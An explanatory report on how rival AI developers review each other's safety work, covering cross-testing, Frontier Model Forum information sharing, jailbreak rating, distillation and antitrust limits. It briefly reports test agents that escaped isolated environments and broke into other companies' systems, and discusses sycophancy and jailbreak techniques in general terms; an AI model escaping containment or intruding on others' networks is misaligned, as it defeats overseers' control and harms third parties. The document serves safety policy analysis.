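# Peer challenge among AI developers: how rivals review each other's safety work, and whether it changes what they do

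## What peer challenge between AI developers means

Peer challenge between AI developers is structured criticism of one company's safety work by another company that builds the same kind of system. The criticism may concern a document, a model or an incident, and the reviewer may deliver it privately or in public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ran the first major exchange of safety tests between rivals only in the summer of 2025.

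### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but definitions differ on which models qualify. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes any highly capable general model that matches or exceeds today's best. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement by four developers, includes only models that exceed all existing ones. Read strictly, that definition would exclude a company whose best model only matched the leader's.

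Most of these companies publish a safety plan that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its plan a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, in 2023. A typical plan centres on capability thresholds. In one version of Anthropic's plan, a model crosses a threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic must then have stronger protections in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published plan. Nine of the plans contain capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would halt development.

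An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do, such as write code that exploits a software flaw, or of what it tends to do, such as deceive its user when that would help it finish a task. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the fault. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes red-teamers using misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model. Some safeguards are inside the model, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, and others are around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, giving the test results and describing the safeguards.

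### Four forms

The easiest form of peer challenge is to review a rival's safety plan. The reviewer needs only the published text, and can ask whether a threshold is specific enough to test and who decides that a model has crossed it. What the reviewer can learn depends on how much the company has written down. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve plans, concludes that they work better for managing a company's own risks than for helping outsiders hold it to account. The plans leave so much to the company's discretion that there is little to verify, and companies put off many of the specifics. Seven of the twelve plans scored zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

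In cross-testing, one developer runs its own evaluations on another developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 and published their results on the same day, in a report by OpenAI (2025) and in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

Developers also share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, such as a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards), an attempted theft, or a dangerous capability found in testing. Six of them do so under a 2025 agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes this sharing as voluntary, continuing and two-way. The paper distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a specific event triggers a formal notice to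 an authority, and from incident response, which means containing the damage. A warning shared this way need not be criticism, but it becomes a challenge when the recipient's model has the same flaw.

Developers can also criticize each other publicly without needing permission. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without disclosing any safety testing. Competitors needed no special access to see that the system card was missing. Google and OpenAI had themselves released models before publishing their system cards, so few critics in the industry had a clean record.

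### How it differs from other scrutiny

Peer challenge competes with three other ways of checking a developer's work.

| Kind of scrutiny | Who looks | What they can see | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | Everything, including unreleased models | A safer product, but also a release on schedule |
| Peer challenge | Staff of a rival developer | Published documents, released models and whatever the reviewed company discloses | Better tests of their own, but also a competitor's embarrassment or secrets |
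| Third-party evaluation | An outside body, neither rival nor government | Whatever the developer agrees to, at most about what an employee sees | Income, reputation and further access |
| Government testing | Public officials | Unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards | National security |

Kumari reports that most testing still happens inside the companies. Their staff have the best view but can still miss things. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

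Third-party evaluators have recently gained much more access to developers' systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of a model from different stages of its training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Embedded evaluators are those with long-term access close to an employee's. The weakness of third-party evaluation is limited independence, since the developer chooses the evaluator and may also pay it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has publicly opposed such commercial ties.

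Government testers, unlike rival developers, have no model to sell. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation their models before release. The agreements cover versions with reduced safeguards and allow tests in classified settings, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. But the center focuses on fewer risks than developers worry about. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Developers also do not always provide the access they volunteer. Four promised in November 2023 to open their models to British testers before release, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit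 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Developers reviewing a rival's models have had less access than newer agreements give to evaluators and officials. The UK government's 2023 paper lists what an outside evaluator needs: enough time, the ability to retrain the model, versions without safety measures, related models for comparison, and every component of the finished product. In the 2025 exchange, each company accessed the other's released models through the ordinary developer interface, with some of the filters outside the model relaxed. Bowman and colleagues had to leave out every evaluation that depends on reading a model's private reasoning.

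### How the practice began

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, identify good practice and build secure channels for sharing information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined later. That September the British Technology Secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and they did so on 27 October, five days before the summit opened. The request covered nine areas, including capability thresholds, evaluations and red-teaming, the reporting of vulnerabilities, and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six companies that responded. The government page that collects the policies lists a seventh, Inflection.

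Publishing the policies let rivals read them. The paper that the government issued alongside them also suggested that developers share details of their risk assessments and safeguards with other AI companies as well as with governments. But it presented this as one of several options and required none of them.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. They promised to publish a safety plan by the next summit, in France, to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. They also promised to "work toward information sharing", but not to review one another. The text lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of outsiders who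 might take part in risk assessment, but does not mention competitors. It also lets a company withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the public benefit. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 there were twenty signatories and twelve published plans.

The 2025 cross-test went beyond anything in these commitments. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called at the time for more such testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Calls for mutual testing grew in 2026. Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release, but said xAI's rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to their own deal to test each other's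 AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### Why rivals, and why not

The simplest argument for having rivals review each other's models is that they know the work. Musk told an interviewer that someone in government who does not build frontier models will find it hard to judge whether one is fit for release, whereas "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

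Rivals also own tests that nobody else has. Much of the research on how to detect harmful tendencies in models happens inside the companies, which publish it late or never, as Bowman and colleagues point out. And because the designer of a test must choose among an enormous number of possible scenarios, no single team can try them all. Two teams that chose separately should miss different things. This seems right as far as it goes, but the evidence from 2025 is thinner than the argument. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside its usual range, such as whether a model turns whistleblower. Yet it also reported that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was already working on. (A company has an obvious reason to put it that way.)

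But rivals also have commercial motives. A reviewer gains if its report makes a competitor look careless, and it may also gain by being lenient, since the competitor will review it next time. It could also use its access for distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the one it is supposed to be testing. There were similar suspicions during the first exchange. In the month the two reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an allegation that OpenAI staff had used Claude while building new models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

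The same rivalry makes developers secretive. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a lost advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have worried that even neutral evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A reviewer employed by a rival would presumably worry them more. The Forum's members do not share unreleased models with one another, so rivals are furthest from doing the testing most likely to stop a dangerous release.

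The opposite danger is that companies that meet to criticise each other's safeguards could also agree on how little to do, or on rules that suit them. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Forum at its founding as possibly the first true AI lobby. Three years later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* (Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that the two companies were lobbying together to make sure that trailing competitors would also have to comply with government rules. That may well be good policy, but it would also impose costs on those competitors.

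These objections apply more to some of the four forms than to others. Secrecy is hardly a concern when a rival reviews a published plan, and it is difficult to collude through open criticism. Both concerns matter a great deal for private exchanges of models and findings, where a rival could learn the most.

Whether peer challenge is worth the trouble depends on whether rivals can find faults that a developer's own staff have missed, whether the developer acts on them, and whether anyone can tell that the review was the cause. The last is the hardest to establish. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, after Anthropic had tested OpenAI's older models but before either company published its findings. OpenAI reported substantial improvements in resistance to misuse and in sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), and Anthropic had found weaknesses in both. But OpenAI also said it was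 already making a major effort to reduce sycophancy, so the order of events does not show whether Anthropic's findings made any difference.

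## Deciding what to share, and through which channel

Before a developer can criticise a rival's safety work, or invite criticism of its own, it has to decide what to reveal and to whom. It can publish, tell a closed group of developers, contact one rival directly, or go to the government first. The right channel depends mostly on who could use the information to fix a problem or to do harm.

### Test methods and results

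When a developer shares a good evaluation with a rival, the rival can run it on its own models at once. It can also train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, after which a high score proves little. Many tests of hacking ability already have this problem because they rely on software flaws with public write-ups, so a model can score well partly by repeating what it has read, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026).

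Some test makers therefore publish only part of a test. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which checks whether a model's safeguards hold against requests for help with weapons, terrorism or crime, has more than 1,010 prompts, of which 500 are public. Other tests may be too dangerous to publish at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes two from its research fund. SecureBio offers its 322 questions on laboratory work with viruses to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Nemesys Insights was holding back about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons until a review judged whether releasing them would be hazardous. A developer that wants rivals to use its tests could publish the design and a few examples, and give the full set only to companies that agree not to train on it.

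Results are riskier to share, because they can show how to misuse a model and can embarrass its maker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts eighteen kinds of information from biological tests by how widely a developer should share them. Eleven are for publication, including the research question, the outline of the method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Four are for trusted networks, which can include other developers: the full threat model (who might attack, and how), the detailed method, the detailed results, and the techniques testers used to get the best performance from the model. The remaining three are specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets, which should stay with the developer and the few others who need them in order to act.

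The Forum allows exceptions depending on the result. If a test suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want the company to publish more, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the company may publish little beyond an overall risk level. The public would then know least about the most worrying results. That is a good reason to include rivals in a trusted network, where they could still examine those results.

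### Vulnerabilities and threats

When one company's researchers find a jailbreak in a rival's model, the rival can fix it, and other developers can check their own models for the same weakness. Publishing the method before the flaw is fixed would mainly help attackers. The Forum's tiers restrict these details to the people who need them until the developer has patched the flaw or a set period, such as twelve months, has passed.

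A finding can harm the company concerned even if it is not published. In 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and the US government took the finding seriously. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic complied by shutting it down for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

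The suspension lasted two weeks. Less capable models also found the software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The criticism led Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless requests. Still, the shutdown was a severe consequence if, as Anthropic maintains, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

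Anthropic then called for a common way to rate jailbreaks, and in November the Forum released a first version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four scores: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Each score runs from zero to three, and capability gain counts most, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak scores zero on capability gain if the attacker could do the same with existing tools. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored at or near zero. The Forum does not yet know whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it advises against relying on the scale for now.

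Information about threats is easier to share. If one developer describes who attacked it and how, the others can watch for the same attackers, and only a company whose defences failed has much reason to be embarrassed. This information is best shared in a closed group, because publishing it would also tell the attackers what the defenders know.

### Capabilities and safeguards

Governments and other developers benefit from knowing that a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, and the developers can test their own models for the same ability. But the news also shows rivals what is now possible, and some may try to match it. A developer therefore has reason to tell the government first and to give rivals enough information to run a test, but not the training method. The government channel already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards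 and Innovation since 2024, and the center had completed more than 40 assessments by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Developers share safeguards so that rivals will copy them, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran the same attacks on four leading models. It searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's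 GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

FAR.AI concluded that the weaker models fell to attacks that other developers already knew how to stop. That is a strong reason to share safeguard designs, at least within a closed group, where attackers cannot study them. But when FAR.AI published its results, Google already belonged to such a group, exchanging information about jailbreaks with Anthropic and OpenAI under an agreement more than a year old. Evidently, a company with access to what its rivals know will not necessarily act on it.

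### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All six of the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed that agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tried sharing information on a small scale, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

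The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting corrupt examples in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
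- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous action by a model.

Much of what rivals might criticise in one another falls outside this list. Sycophancy, which Anthropic tested for in OpenAI's models in 2025, has no obvious place on it, and neither does a weak safety plan.

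Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn from each other only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards and training models to close known safety gaps. A company that learns that a rival's model has a new hacking ability may therefore test its own model for that ability, but may not use the information to give its model the ability. This rule would be hard to enforce, because engineers who read the warning will still remember it when they return to other work.

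Little detail is known about what members have shared. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it said the sharing had led to concrete improvements across its member companies. It plans to try the arrangement with other frontier developers, which could include xAI.

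These claims are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them. The Forum has named no flaw that a member fixed because of a rival's warning, and has given no figures for how often members share. The agreement is not public. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that outsiders cannot tell how binding it is or how anyone enforces it. They also do not know how quickly a member should pass on a discovery, or whether the recipient has to reply. The Forum's board consists of one executive from each member company, so the Forum is not a neutral source.

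### When an incident needs more than sharing

The Forum's 2026 brief treats sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to it as separate jobs. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in incidents disclosed in July 2026. The developer's engineers have to contain the agent and find out what went wrong, perhaps with outside investigators. The law may also require the developer to notify an authority within a fixed time. Rivals need to know how the agent got out so they can check their own test environments.

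The brief gives practical reasons for keeping these apart. If a warning to rivals automatically triggered a legal duty to report, companies would give fewer warnings. If a company has to report the cause by a deadline, before it knows what the cause is, the report will contain guesses. And an authority that receives reports still needs staff who can act on them.

Rivals can probably help each other most with near misses. An agent's failed escape attempt may fall below the threshold for a formal report, yet other developers could learn a good deal from it. The brief recommends voluntary channels for such cases. It also argues for defining reportable incidents narrowly, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm authorities. That concern is fair, but one would also expect it from an industry body whose members would have to file the reports. The Frontier Model Forum itself plays no part in mandatory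 reporting, according to slides it presented at a government workshop.

### Distillation, where safety and profit coincide

In April 2026 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models through distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that outside researchers can also use distillation legitimately if they are not building a commercial competitor.

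The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains how hostile distillation works. A copier may send a model difficult science problems, ask for its reasoning step by step, and save the questions, reasoning and answers as training data. A copier may also ask the model to mark someone else's work and explain its criteria. Each of these requests can be innocent, so a company that sees only its own traffic will struggle to tell a copier from a keen customer. Companies hope that comparing what they see will help them recognise the practice sooner and identify who is behind it.

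An anonymous source in the same news report said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The safety argument is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that anyone can misuse the copy if the copier releases it openly.

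The safety concern is reasonable, but the companies' financial interest would have been enough to motivate them. The episode therefore shows that these rivals can work together against an outside competitor, but not whether they would share a finding that helped only the public. Even here they held back because they were unsure what competition law allowed. The companies have also not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

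In cross-testing, a rival's safety testers may want to see a model's reasoning or know how it judges an answer, so their requests can look much like those of someone trying to copy the model.

### Cryptography, where the government came first

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

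The companies did publish what defenders most need to know. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. The companies urged everyone to move to those standards faster, and both intend to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

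Going to the government first made sense because neither company could fix the problem. Anthropic can repair a jailbreak in Claude by itself, but a weakness in widely used cryptography affects many organisations, and a government is better placed to get them to act. On 2 December US officials had called for a faster switch without explaining exactly why. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing Axios, describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

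However, secrecy may not delay others for long. If two companies could find such weaknesses independently, a third probably can, and the companies warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The National Security Agency had asked them to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies made a similar argument in reply, saying in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

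The case is an incomplete example of peer challenge. The two rivals agreed on what to tell the public, which is rare, but they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, checked each other's work, or warned Google and other developers.

### Safety research that stays inside one company

*On closed-door AI safety research* argues that when a developer keeps a safety technique to itself, its rivals release models that the technique would have made safer. Those rivals may also spend months rediscovering it, while outside researchers have to guess which problems the companies have already solved. The essay suggests several motives for what it calls safety hoarding. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It may also prefer not to publish a technique it considers too expensive to use, since critics would ask why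 the company wasn't using it.

The evidence for hoarding is mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said it did publish most of its research on existential risk, but Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback against publishing such work. Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers. Even by the essay's account, ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most of the unpublished research.

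A commenter on the essay raises a good objection to the commercial explanation. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes, but they have little reason to pay one supplier extra for lowering the risk of human extinction, because everybody shares that benefit. If so, companies have little to gain by withholding research on the worst risks. But the same research often both reduces those risks and improves the product. For example, a technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes it safer and more useful to customers.

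The best argument against openness is that some findings, such as a working jailbreak, are dangerous to publish. Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, developers devised training on human feedback to align models, and it also made chatbots commercially successful. Early results can cause false alarm. Some people also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

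These dangers call for different kinds of secrecy. A developer that finds a jailbreak can usually tell its rivals in confidence, because the main concern is that criminals will use it. A closed group of developers is little help for sharing research that makes models more capable, since the rivals in the group are the main concern. Much safety research carries neither danger. Even in biology, where the fear of misuse is greatest, the Forum recommends that developers publish most kinds of information about their tests.

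### Choosing a channel

The Forum's tiers cover only biological tests, but similar reasoning works for the other things that a developer might share.

| What to share | What a rival could do with it | Main cost of revealing it | Where to take it first | When to go wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Run the test, or train on the answers | The test stops measuring ability | Publish the design; give the questions to a rival directly | When models have outgrown the test |
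| Test results | Look for the same fault; use a bad result in marketing | Embarrassment, and hints for misuse | Publish the main findings; give details to a closed group | When the developer has fixed any exploitable fault |
| Vulnerabilities | Check and repair its own model | Attackers may use the flaw before there is a fix | The company whose model has the flaw, then a closed group | After a fix or a set period |
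| Threats | Block the same attackers | Attackers learn what defenders know | A closed group | When publicity no longer helps the attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | Test for the ability, or try to match it | A faster race, and ideas for attackers | Government, then a closed group without the training method | When defenders have had time to prepare |
| Incidents | Check its own systems for the same failure | Lawsuits, penalties and lost trust | The victims and any authority that the law names, then a closed group | When the developer understands the cause |
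| Safeguard designs | Copy them | A lost selling point, and help for attackers | Publish the general technique; give details to a closed group | When the details no longer help attackers |

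## Agreeing the terms: access, competition law and liability

A developer that wants a rival to test its model with the filters relaxed, or to report faults in confidence, needs an agreement with that rival. The two companies' lawyers have to settle what the reviewer may see, keep and publish. They also have to consider the risk that a court will treat the cooperation as collusion, and that a rival's warning will be used as evidence against the company that received it.

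### What a testing agreement has to settle

The choice of which models to test probably matters most. If the companies test only released models, neither reveals much to the other, but customers will already be using a model when the reviewer finds a fault in it. Testing unreleased models could stop a dangerous release, but it would also show a rival what is coming and roughly when. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in 2025 because they feared attracting regulators' attention. One compromise would be to let the rival test a model shortly before its release, when there is little left to keep secret, although this would also leave little time to fix any faults.

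The companies must also decide how the reviewer reaches the model. The application programming interface (API), the connection that paying software developers use, lets a reviewer send questions and read the answers. It costs little and keeps the weights and training methods private. But the reviewer cannot freely retrain the model to see what a determined attacker could get out of it, and will often struggle to tell why it behaved badly. Deeper access would help with both, but it would reveal how the model works. The Indian Express reports that developers negotiating with outside evaluators have discussed barring the evaluators from working at another developer at the same time and having employees watch them work. A rival's staff could not comply with that ban, because they already work at another developer.

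If the safeguards stay on, the reviewer tests what customers use. With some of them off, it can find out what the model would do if an attacker got past the filters, including whether it would refuse. These results are easy to misread, because a model that gives a dangerous answer without its filters may be reasonably safe with them. The reviewer's staff also gain access to the dangerous answers, so the reviewed company has to trust its rival's security.

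Deleting the test data protects the reviewed company against copying and leaks. But without transcripts the two sides cannot settle disputes about what the model did, and the reviewer will find it harder to check a later version for the same fault. The reviewer could perhaps keep its questions, scores and the few transcripts that support its main findings, and delete everything else by an agreed date.

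A contract can easily ban distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), but it is harder to define what a reviewer may learn. *OpenAI vs. Claude* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms already forbid customers to train competing models on Claude or use it to build a competing product. Before Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025, OpenAI had reportedly been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety questions, including questions about self-harm, and using the results to adjust its models. OpenAI called such comparisons standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation but did not explain how. If a reviewer finds that a rival's model handles self-harm better than its own, it should improve its own model. A contract should therefore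 forbid distillation but allow the reviewer to act on what it learned from the tests.

The interests of the two companies differ most sharply over publication. The public has little reason to trust a report that the reviewed company can veto, while a reviewer with complete freedom might publish a trade secret or a working attack. Developers' dealings with outside evaluators suggest how hard the bargaining could be. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Yet The Indian Express cited people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Its talks with some evaluators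 seemed to have progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Redaction is a reasonable compromise, but the information a company most wants to keep secret may be what a reader needs to judge the risk. Two rivals reviewing each other would at least bargain as equals, since each could redact the other's report in return. That might discourage both from redacting too much, or both might remove so much that neither report is useful.

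A right of reply lets the reviewed company correct mistakes, such as a poor score caused by a badly configured test. It needs a deadline, or the company could keep arguing until the model is out of date. It also needs to exclude a veto. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, but in a peer review, a right of approval would let the company block or change its rival's conclusions.

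### The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried to put some of these terms into a legally binding contract, as The Information first reported on 21 September. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of that report, says the two companies and their lawyers had been working to complete an agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary, adds that the draft excluded unreleased models.

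The terms were cautious. The draft would have made the testing a legal obligation, but access would have been much the same as in 2025. It is unclear whether "data" included the models' answers, which safeguards the companies would have relaxed, or who would have controlled publication.

Many later accounts describe the talks as ongoing. Mint reported that the companies "are negotiating" the agreement, and the London law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026), still described live negotiations in late October. This looks like a misreading of The Information's report, whose headline says that the companies "neared" a deal and whose introduction refers to a possible solution in "the recent past".

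How the talks ended is unknown. SBS reports that one person familiar with them could not say whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and that both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a podcast saying that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". There seem to be no later reports that they signed it. Ehsan argues that a company's lawyers might reject such a deal because revealing where its model fails would harm the company immediately, while everyone would share the safety benefit. That is a plausible reason for any company to hesitate, but Ehsan has no evidence that it decided the outcome of these talks. The timing also does not show that the July incident ended them.

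The agreement probably would not have prevented that incident. The agents ran on unreleased models, which caused the most trouble that summer and which Anthropic would have had no right to test. Anthropic might still have found similar behaviour in OpenAI's released models.

### What US competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a court has to establish whether the companies made an agreement. A developer that delays its own model because it is worried has not made one. Felstead illustrates the boundary with OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But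 the other developer would presumably have to consent to the assistance, so carrying out the promise could amount to an agreement between competitors.

If there was an agreement, the court decides how strictly to judge it. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal *per se*, meaning the court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A better or cheaper product counts as a benefit, but a company cannot defend an agreement simply by arguing that it made the world safer.

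Sharing test results leaves each company free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. It can also improve the products, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good case. An agreement to slow down is different because it limits what the participants offer their customers. Felstead considers a plan in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold, and all pause until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, a classic example of what the Sherman Act was meant to stop.

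A testing agreement can become riskier under competition law if it obliges a company to postpone a release when its rival finds a serious danger. The tests would then matter much more, but the companies would also have promised each other to hold back products. It is legally safer to leave the decision to the company that owns the model, although that company may then ignore the findings. Testing unreleased models adds another risk, because rivals who know each other's launch plans can adjust their own without promising anything.

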